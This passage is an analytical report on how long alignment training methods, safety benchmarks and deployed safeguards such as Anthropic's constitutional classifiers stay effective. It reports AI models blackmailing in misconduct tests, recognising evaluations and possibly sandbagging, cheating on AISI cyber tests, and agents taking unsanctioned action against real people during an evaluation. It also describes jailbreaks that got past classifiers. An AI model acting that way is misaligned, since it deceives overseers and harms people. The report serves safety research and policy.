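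Kutasov and colleagues concluded that such behaviour came mostly from a gap in their training, rather than from training that had accidentally rewarded it. In unfamiliar situations, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, which included a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI. Further reinforcement learning improved the model's behaviour, which would be surprising if reinforcement learning had caused the problem.

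Their diagnosis suggests why progress in capabilities can make safety training outdated. Bengio and colleagues report that capability gains increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. According to Kutasov and colleagues, the tasks developers use for this kind of training are multiplying and changing quickly, so safety data that once covered a model's behaviour may no longer do so. The technique still worked on chats, but the model was now doing work that didn't resemble them.

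Anthropic first tried training on scenarios that closely resembled the test. In one experiment, about 10,000 examples of a model declining to misbehave reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included careful reasoning about the model's values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios of this kind, still misbehaved more often than later models in situations very different from its training. Anthropic used this training only for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. It released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and Opus 4.5, which did not receive this training, in November.

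The replacement examples were less direct. In them, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, so Claude itself never has to decide whether to misbehave. Three million tokens (words or fragments of words) of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrites each answer to fit its constitution, the rate of misconduct rose from about 1 per cent to 19 per cent.

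Anthropic's constitution changed too. The principles of 2022 were short instructions for comparing or revising answers. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is a long account of the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and the company calls it "the final authority on our vision for Claude". When Anthropic announced the document, it stressed that the text explains the reasons behind the company's intentions. Anthropic has Claude use the document to write training examples and rank possible responses. The ranking closely resembles the AI feedback of 2022.

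Anthropic also trains Claude on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI systems behave well, before teaching it to hold a conversation. In Kutasov and colleagues' best experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic has applied the new methods to every production model since Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues warn that the new methods do not replace good reinforcement learning, and found that the gains from each method added to those from the others.

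Other researchers have tested shaping behaviour early in training, with mixed results. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), adding documents about well-behaved AI to the pretraining data reduced a misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent. The paper presents this as a complement to post-training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the effect in a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents in which AI systems behave well, a second on the same number in which they behave badly, and a third on neither. All three were then given the same reasoning training.

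On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. In more realistic chats, the first two scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. On agentic tasks, the average scores of all three did not differ significantly.

OpenAI's result is a reason for caution about using stories of good and bad AI on their own, but it does not contradict Anthropic's result. OpenAI left out later safety training to isolate the effect of the stories, whereas Anthropic combines its documents with further safety training. Anthropic's documents also explain a specific set of values, which OpenAI listed among the approaches it had not yet tried.

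In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI reported better results from reinforcement learning. They wrote conversations that test 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, in 12 fields including health and law. They replaced 5 per cent of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one trained using the same amount of computation.

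The new model did better on 44 of 53 alignment tests, and its scores averaged 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. In another experiment, using only conversations about health improved scores on 17 tests unrelated to health. The researchers do not report whether OpenAI uses the method in its products.

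OpenAI gives a broader account of GPT-6 Astra, writing that its alignment work spans "the entire training stack", from the choice of pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. The model works through many examples to learn to apply the Model Spec, OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave. OpenAI also trains the model against an automated attacker that hides malicious instructions in material the model reads. Resistance to such attacks rose from 96.23 per cent in the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 99.79 per cent in Astra.

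### New techniques in old families

The table lists the main techniques and the evidence that leading developers use them. "In use" means that a developer's own documents support continued use, even if the developer calls the technique something else.

| Technique | First published | First known use in a leading model | Latest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback on language models | September 2020, for the summarisation work | March 2022, InstructGPT | September 2026: Anthropic still has crowd workers choose between answers | In use at Anthropic, layered with newer methods; unclear at OpenAI |
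| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | 2023, Claude | September 2026: Anthropic trains Claude towards its constitution | In use, with a much longer constitution |
| Direct preference optimization | May 2023 | 2024, Llama 3 | March 2025: a survey of continuing research | Unclear at leading developers |
| Deliberative alignment | December 2024 | September 2024, o1 | September 2026: GPT-6 Astra reasons about OpenAI's policies | In use, though OpenAI no longer stresses the name |
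| Safe-completion training | August 2025 | August 2025, GPT-5 | September 2026: OpenAI measures GPT-6 Astra by it | In use, with some refusal training |
| Training on scenarios that resemble a misconduct test | May 2026 | September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | May 2026: Anthropic names only two models that received it | Dropped |
| Training on ethical advice and constitution documents | May 2026 | November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 | May 2026: Anthropic reports use in every later production model | In use, layered |
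| Alignment pretraining with stories about AI | January 2026 | None confirmed | March 2026: OpenAI's mostly negative result | Experimental |
| Reinforcement learning on beneficial traits | June 2026 | None confirmed | June 2026: OpenAI's experiments | Experimental |

Developers have trained language models using human preferences since at least 2020 and using written principles since 2022. Both approaches are still in use, and Anthropic combines them. Seven techniques reached leading models between March 2022 and November 2025, nearly two a year, but most were added to older techniques rather than replacing them. Only one of the seven is documented as having been dropped, after about two months. Training data and settings change faster than the techniques, sometimes from one model to the next.

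How these changes affected a rule would depend on how specifically it described a method. If a government had required developers in March 2022 to train their models on human preferences, Anthropic could still have complied in 2026 while adding a constitution. If the rule had required people to label every harmful answer, it would have obstructed Constitutional AI nine months later. A rule that required models to refuse every question in a sensitive category would have conflicted with safe-completion training in 2025.

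A rule can also do little for safety even if it names a method that developers still use. Claude 4 would have satisfied a requirement to train on human feedback, but that training did not prevent blackmail in the tests. The rule would have needed to cover the situations in which people use the model, which changed faster than the technique did.

### What developers do not disclose

The evidence that techniques last is weaker than the table may suggest, because developers publish much more about how they test their models than about how they train them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, but its training section describes post-training in one sentence. That sentence gives the aim of matching the constitution's values and names no technique. Another passage confirms that crowd workers still choose between answers, but does not specify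 how much their choices influence the model. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the training methods of the earlier Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as undisclosed.

OpenAI's account of how it trained GPT-6 Astra covers reinforcement learning and written policies but does not mention human comparisons of model outputs. If this omission means OpenAI had stopped using human feedback, the company used it for at most about four and a half years after InstructGPT. Otherwise, its use there has no known end date.

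Short-lived techniques are even easier to miss. The public knows how briefly Anthropic trained on test-like scenarios because its researchers described it more than seven months after Sonnet 4.5 came out. Developers may have tried and dropped other techniques without describing them, so the one documented case is a minimum. Nearly all the detailed evidence also comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, and other leading developers may have kept or dropped different methods. There is good evidence that the two families have persisted at Anthropic, but how quickly developers across the industry drop techniques is unknown.

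## How quickly safety evaluations wear out

Safety tests are better documented in public than training techniques, because researchers publish many of the tests and post models' scores on leaderboards. It is harder to decide when a test has ended, since people can keep running it long after its results have stopped being very informative.

An evaluation usually loses its value in one of three ways. Saturation occurs when scores reach the ceiling, so the test no longer separates leading models. Contamination occurs when test items leak into training data, so a model can score well by remembering the answers. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it, which matters if the model then behaves differently than it would with real users. Harder questions can fix saturation and new ones can fix contamination, but neither change necessarily prevents a model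 from recognising the test.

Safety tests can also become outdated through concept drift, a change in the real-world meaning of what a benchmark measures. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) examines this problem, drawing on interviews with five people who have built or maintained safety benchmarks. A test for hate speech, for example, falls behind as people coin new insults. Many benchmarks also seem to be neglected. Solanke (2026), in *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, catalogued 195 AI safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026 and classed the code repositories of 137 as stale. A stale repository does not prove that a test has stopped working, since a finished set of questions may need no changes, but it suggests that nobody is checking for leaked items or outdated terms.

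### Scores that reach the ceiling

The broadest survey of saturation, *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022), predates ChatGPT. It collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. Of these, 654 had enough results to plot the record score over at least a year. Some benchmarks used several measures, so there were 1,079 curves. The record rose steadily in 460 curves, rose early and then flattened in 378, and stayed flat before a late jump in 241.

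Some of the 378 curves flattened for reasons other than saturation. Ott and colleagues point out that a record can also stop rising because methods have stalled or researchers have lost interest. The late jumps show that a test can appear saturated and then become informative again.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, use a stricter definition. They call a benchmark saturated when the leading models score too close together to separate statistically and are also near the benchmark's ceiling. To measure this, they compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

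index = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE = √( (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n )

SE is the standard error, roughly the gap that chance alone would produce, and n is the number of questions. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, the best model scores 92 per cent and the fifth-best scores 90 per cent. The standard error is about 0.04, R is about 0.5 and the index is 0.78, which counts as high saturation. If the fifth-best model scored 80 per cent, the index would be 0.002.

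Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 had a saturation index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9. These counts depend heavily on one choice in the formula. A textbook standard error divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by its square root to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. With the textbook version, the two-point gap in the example is about five times its standard error, and the index drops to almost zero. When they tried that version, the benchmarks kept nearly the same ranking, but only 18 per cent stayed in the same saturation class, out of five classes. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark would count as saturated if five models were stuck at 40 per cent. The study is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

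About 43 per cent of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55 per cent of those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cautions against treating this result as a law of benchmark ageing.

If the risk of saturation were constant, the share of saturated benchmarks would rise much more steeply with age. Even if every benchmark in the youngest group were two years old, the 43 per cent figure would imply a half-life of about 30 months, and about three-quarters of benchmarks would be saturated after five years. One explanation is that newer benchmarks saturate faster. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a life cycle that has shrunk from years to months, and advises launching a test only when the best models score between 0.1 and 10 per cent. Another explanation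 is that old tests that had saturated and fallen out of use had little chance of being included in the sample, because Akhtar and colleagues kept only benchmarks with up-to-date leaderboards and drew many of them from tests that had appeared in at least five developer reports.

The design of a test affects how long it lasts. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) explains that easy questions stop being informative first, because every strong model answers them correctly, so the useful part of the test shrinks as models improve. In Akhtar and colleagues' sample, benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, and expert-written ones held up better than others of a similar age. Keeping the questions private made no measurable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show that secrecy doesn't help.

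### Safety scores that follow capability

Most of those benchmarks test general abilities such as reasoning and coding. Safety tests will reach their ceilings at a similar pace only if models score higher on them simply by becoming more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked whether this happens.

They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks into a single capability score, which accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation between models. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100 per cent means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to score as less safe.

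| Safety test | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82% |
| ANLI | Resistance to trick questions about what a text implies | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 81% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | 33% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resistance to prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31% |
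| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lack of hazardous biological knowledge | −88% |

About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. TruthfulQA correlated with general capability more strongly than the capability benchmarks did with one another (68 per cent on average). Ren and colleagues warn of "safetywashing", in which developers present such scores as progress on safety when they have only built a stronger model.

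These correlations also suggest which tests will saturate without any work on safety. ANLI consists of examples that the leading models of its day got wrong. It may once have measured something distinct, but by 2024 its scores were hard to distinguish from general performance. Resistance to jailbreaks did not improve with capability, so stronger models alone would not saturate those tests. However, the evidence covers only models available in 2024, and a correlation across models does not show when any test wore out.

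### Leaked and faulty questions

Contamination is hard to separate from ordinary ageing. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems, including leaked items and wrong answers, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied. Those 40 were more saturated than the rest, but they were also about 20 months older on average.

Akhtar and colleagues recount that OpenAI found two problems with SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks. Scores increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the relevant code in training, which inflated them, and some of the automatic checks rejected correct solutions, which lowered them. A plateau on the leaderboard therefore did not show the limit of models' abilities.

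Developers can respond by updating an old test with new material. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities, but 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Some of the difference may be because the model had memorised older vulnerabilities, though the newer ones could also be harder. Either way, the rebuilt test could again show improvement without OpenAI needing a new kind of evaluation.

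### Models that recognise a test

In 2024, Claude 3 Opus noticed an out-of-place sentence during a retrieval test and guessed that it had been put there as a joke or to check its attention. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) traces how this curiosity became a measurement problem. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about being evaluated in up to a third of some tests for deceptive behaviour. Anthropic reported that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training.

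Those figures count only what a model writes down. Li and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured how well models can tell evaluations from real use. They gave 12 models records of AI conversations and tasks, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which was which. Their main measure is the probability that a model rates a random evaluation as more test-like than a random case of real use, which would be 0.5 if the model were guessing. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

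*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that internal activity differs between test prompts and real-use prompts in all six models it covers. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), also using internal activity, finds that the ability to distinguish the two kinds of prompt grows with model size along a regular curve.

None of this proves that models behave differently in tests, because a model that can identify an evaluation when asked may never do so unprompted. Li and colleagues did not measure how often models do this unprompted, but they cite several experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals linked to awareness of being tested and the model's safety-related behaviour changed. A model that recognises a test might behave better because it is being watched, misbehave because the consequences are not real,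 or deliberately underperform if the test measures dangerous skills. Bengio and colleagues warn that developers could therefore miss dangerous capabilities before release.

Models can also exploit loopholes in a test. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A high score may therefore reflect a flaw in the setup, whether or not the model recognised that it was being tested.

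Even tests for evaluation awareness have needed replacing. An earlier benchmark from 2025 used a fixed collection of transcripts and five questions chosen because they worked well on GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions could understate other models' awareness by up to 0.08 on the same scale. They still showed each model a transcript and asked where it came from, but they gathered new transcripts and chose the questions separately for each model.

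### TruthfulQA and WMDP

TruthfulQA, released in September 2021, has 817 questions that test whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Researchers commonly used it in experiments on truthfulness and deception. In July 2024, less than three years after its release, Ren and colleagues concluded that for chat models it had become little more than another measure of accuracy.

TruthfulQA's weakness may have existed before it was discovered, and the benchmark has no clear retirement date. A high score still shows that a model avoids certain errors, but it is poor evidence that the model is honest.

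The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), released in March 2024, tests knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could help someone carry out an attack. Ren and colleagues scored it in reverse, so that knowing less counted as safer, and found correlations with capability between −81 and −88 per cent, which means that more capable models tended to know more of the hazardous material.

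WMDP should wear out faster as a measure of how much a model knows than as a test of techniques that remove or suppress dangerous knowledge. As a measure, it will saturate once the leading models can answer nearly every question. Progress in capabilities does not make it less useful for testing removal techniques, because a model that starts out knowing every answer gives the technique more to remove. In a survival table, WMDP would need a separate row for each use.

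### The AI Security Institute's cyber ranges

AISI has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. It first questioned chatbots, then set capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden flag. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level challenge. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that a year later Anthropic's model succeeded on 73 per cent of attempts at that level.

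These challenges test skills in isolation, but a real attack links many steps across several machines. So AISI built cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to take over from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a person about 20 hours.

AISI had published results for seven models on two cyber ranges by late March 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next-best model averaged 16. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later version succeeded in six of ten attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten.

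AISI had warned in April that undefended ranges would soon no longer distinguish between the strongest models. It then spent five months designing, building and securing a network called Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

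OpenAI's models beat AISI's cyber range the first time the institute used it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last much longer. The conditions favoured the models, because AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The results therefore don't show how the public versions would perform, but they show that a simple success rate can no longer rank these two models.

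Zero Energy was still useful for comparing models. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, which showed a sharp change between generations. Of the two models that succeeded, GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper. Constantin reports that its median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. In July 2026, AISI also used The Last Ones, which leading models had already beaten, to measure how far open-weight models trailed the frontier.

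| Test | First released or reported | First dated sign of wear | Remaining use |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | September 2021 | July 2024: scores closely track capability | Checking for common misconceptions |
| WMDP | March 2024 | None established | Testing the removal of hazardous knowledge |
| The Last Ones | By March 2026 | April 2026: first complete solution | Comparing less capable models |
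| Zero Energy | December 2026 | December 2026: two models succeed in every completed run | Comparing speed and cost |

Models keep improving while a hard test is being built, which shortens the time the test stays useful. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded the revised trend.

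If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, it will slightly more than double during five months of construction. A range that is four times longer than the best models can handle when work begins would be only about twice as long as they can handle when it opens, and models would catch up about four months later. This is a rough guide, because AISI based its estimates on narrower tasks than a full range, but a test built for today's models will still have lost much of its headroom by the time it opens.

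Some cyber tests still leave room for models to score higher. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model succeeded on 39 per cent of the Hard challenges and none of the Elite ones in FrontierCyber, a test that uses real software and hardware.

### Formats that outlast individual tests

AISI mostly added new kinds of evaluation to those it already had. When it tested Mythos Preview in April 2026, it still used capture-the-flag challenges alongside the newer ranges. Zero Energy is much harder than The Last Ones, but in both, the model has to break into a simulated network.

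Other formats have lasted too. In September 2024, AISI described automatically scored question sets as a common way to assess models quickly, and in June 2026 it released a new benchmark in which AI systems are asked to disclose what they are. Its specialists have also kept attacking models' safeguards, although they now automate some of the work. In February 2026, its red team published an automated technique for finding jailbreaks that work against the best-defended systems.

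Test settings change much faster than test formats. AISI gave models up to 2.5 million tokens per run on its easier capture-the-flag challenges, 50 million on the harder ones and 100 million on the ranges. Mythos Preview was still improving at the highest limit. A test with an old token limit could therefore underestimate a new model even if nobody had leaked or solved its tasks.

The security measures around a test may need replacing too. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI's way of containing models had become inadequate, and it later described changes it had made to the security of its evaluations. It continued cyber testing.

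Evaluation formats have been in use for years, but a particular test may stop being useful for ranking the leading models within months. Similarly, in alignment training, families of methods have lasted longer than the techniques within them. However, the evidence on evaluations comes largely from one institute, and developers may keep or drop tests at a different pace when they revise their own testing policies.

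### Would a rule requiring "model evaluation" age too?

If a regulator had required developers in April 2026 to test every new model on The Last Ones, the required test would no longer have been able to rank the strongest models by the end of the year. If the rule had instead required a simulated network attack, developers could have moved on to Zero Energy without an amendment. A rule requiring only "model evaluation" would have allowed every change in AISI's methods since 2023.

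The broadest wording lasts longest, but it also gives developers the most freedom to choose a worn-out test. A company could run TruthfulQA every year and accurately report that it had evaluated its models. The regulator could prevent this by setting conditions for an acceptable test, such as evidence that it still separates leading models and a check for leaked questions. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark creators decide in advance when they will revise or retire a test, and a rule could require the same. But someone would still have to choose the statistical formula for measuring saturation, and in their study, changing the formula moved most benchmarks into a different saturation class.

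The harm an outdated test does also depends on what a high score leads to. If a rule required extra safeguards for any model that completed The Last Ones, the strongest models could all trigger it. The test would then no longer distinguish between them, but the result would still be correct, since they could all carry out that attack. If a rule instead allowed the release of any model that scored well on TruthfulQA, developers could meet it by making their models more capable without making them more honest, so a pass could give false reassurance.

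Evaluation awareness threatens both kinds of rule. A model that recognises a test could hide a dangerous skill and avoid the alarm, or behave well enough to earn the certificate. Switching to another named test might not help, because question sets, red-teaming and cyber ranges all rely on the assumption that a model behaves similarly in tests and in use. Developers can at least check that assumption with Li and colleagues' tool, which measures how easily models identify a benchmark as a test. A rule could require developers to report that figure alongside the score.

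## How safeguards on deployed models have changed

When an evaluation suggests that a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, its developer can still release it with safeguards against that use. Some are built into the model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or deliberately leaving gaps in its knowledge. Others are outside the model, including filters on conversations, checks on users and security for the model's files.

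Anthropic has trained Claude to refuse harmful requests since the first models in 2023, but training alone proved weak against people determined to get around it. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a Claude model protected only by its training refused 14 per cent of prompts designed to extract information about chemical weapons.

Developers kept refusal training and added other protections, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model released in June 2026, very rarely refused harmless questions in areas such as user wellbeing and bias. However, their answers about suicide and self-harm were in some ways worse than those of earlier models. Anthropic largely fixed this by editing the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before every conversation), which is much quicker than retraining.

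### Filters trained on written rules

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic put two classifiers around the model. A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, in this case harmful and harmless. The researchers began with a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content and is separate from the one that shapes Claude's character. For example, explaining high-school chemistry was permitted, but acquiring restricted chemicals was not.

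A language model then wrote example requests and answers for each category. The researchers translated and paraphrased these to add variety, mixed in harmless text, and trained the classifiers on the result. One classifier checked each request, and the other checked the answer as the model wrote it, estimating after every token how likely the full answer was to be harmful and cutting it off if the estimate passed a threshold. To cover a new threat, Anthropic could edit the list, generate new examples and retrain.

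Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to defeat a prototype safeguard, offering up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got the guarded model to answer all ten forbidden questions at least half as fully as an unguarded model would. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests. An improved version refused more than 95 per cent of the chemical-weapons prompts, raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7 per cent to computing costs.

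Human testers spent the 3,000 hours on an earlier system. The researchers used automated tests to evaluate the improved version, which had the low refusal rate. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that works on most forbidden questions in a subject.

A year after the first paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) traced some of the remaining weaknesses to the use of separate classifiers for the request and the answer. It replaced the pair with a single "exchange" classifier that reads the answer together with the request. The new classifier cost about 50 per cent more to run.

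To cut costs, the developer put a smaller classifier in front of the large one. The small classifier checks every exchange and passes about a tenth of them to the large one. It costs about a third as much to run, so the average cost per exchange is 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43 per cent of the cost of running the large classifier on everything. A false alarm from the small classifier usually leads to a second check rather than a refusal, so the developer can set a low threshold for flagging exchanges.

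The last step was to use calculations that the guarded model makes anyway. A linear probe takes the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and turns them into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w·a + b)

where a is the list of activations, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ is the logistic function. During training, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word would not condemn a whole answer. In the final system, a probe screens everything, and a second probe and a classifier jointly judge whatever it flags.

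Cunningham and colleagues had people attack each version. They counted a serious failure when a single strategy got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions at least half as fully as an unguarded model would have.

| System | Attempts | Serious failures | Failures per million attempts | Computing cost (first generation = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation: separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 1 |
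| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1.5 |
| Two-stage classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.28 |
| Two stages with probes | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.04 |

The savings are much better established than the gain in protection. If the first and last systems were equally weak, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in seven. The researchers also changed the questions and the rewards between some of the tests, and experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version. By contrast, the final system needed only about 1 per cent more computing power, and it flagged 0.05 per cent of exchanges in a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic.

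### Five months of Claude Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. It sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, instead of refusing them as before, and notified the user. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

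5 per cent is far above 0.05 per cent, even allowing for the many exchanges a session can contain. The difference comes from what Anthropic chose to block. Its earlier classifiers had covered a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but Fable 5 could help with research that earlier models could not, so the company blocked almost all biology at launch and planned to narrow the block later.

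The safeguards affected some uses more than others. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93 to 56 per cent when the safeguards intervened. On the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it handled itself and 17.6 per cent of those diverted to Opus 4.8, or 22.0 per cent overall. Those figures imply that the safeguards diverted about 15 per cent of the tasks, at least three times the rate in ordinary sessions.

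Anthropic began changing the safeguards almost immediately. One safeguard covered work on frontier language models, and Anthropic had hidden it from users. The company soon told Fortune (2026) that hiding it had been "the wrong tradeoff" and that it would make the safeguard visible.

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models, having learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, much weaker models could produce the same results. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. The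 99 per cent figure covers only one known technique, so it does not show how well the classifier would block others.

Biology safeguards, by contrast, became less restrictive. By 7 August, Anthropic had rewritten the constitution for its biology classifier to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked.

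Fable 5.1, released in September, was better at hacking than Fable 5, so Anthropic kept a wide safety margin, deliberately blocking some requests that were probably harmless. Even so, its classifiers blocked fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's had at launch. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the safeguards on Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, blocked 55 per cent fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says these safeguards are as strong as before.

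### Tests from outside the companies

Most of these figures come from the company that built the safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, provides an outside check by comparing the safeguards against biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart. The institute's experts needed 10 minutes to defeat the first system's safeguards and more than seven hours to defeat the second's.

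The roughly fortyfold increase shows that safeguards can improve quickly, but it comes from only two systems. AISI found uneven progress elsewhere. Simple, widely available methods still broke the safeguards on some recent systems, and a system with strong safeguards on biology could have much weaker ones on other subjects. AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Fable 5 may be harder to break, since over 1,000 hours of an external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak, although AISI made progress towards one in a brief test before the launch.

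Published defences have often failed in later tests. Bengio and colleagues describe a continuing contest in which developers fix known weaknesses and attackers look for new ones. A classifier therefore stays useful for less time than most software, because people are actively trying to get past it.

Greater capability does not by itself make a model harder to jailbreak, as Ren and colleagues found with earlier models. In AISI's tests, scores on a science benchmark accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance to attack. The institute concluded that a safeguard's strength depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into it. Anthropic, for instance, doubled the number of staff working on cyber safeguards in the month before it launched Fable 5.

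### Removing dangerous knowledge

Classifiers protect a model only while its developer controls the system it runs on. People who download an open-weight model can run it without the classifiers. Researchers have therefore tried to limit dangerous knowledge in the model itself, either by filtering the training data or by suppressing the knowledge after training.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested models with 6.9 billion parameters whose training data had been filtered to remove biology text that could help someone cause harm. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training. On proxy tests for knowledge of biological threats, it worked about as well as existing safeguards applied after training. The filtered models could still use hazardous information if a user put it in the prompt. Circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts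 to produce harmful content, helped to prevent this, so the researchers recommend using both.

Specialised biology models are the clearest cases of developers relying on filtering pretraining data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, and that the developers of ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. It also cites work on language models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in larger models. If that pattern holds for frontier models, which are hundreds of times larger, filtering could stay effective for longer than a classifier.

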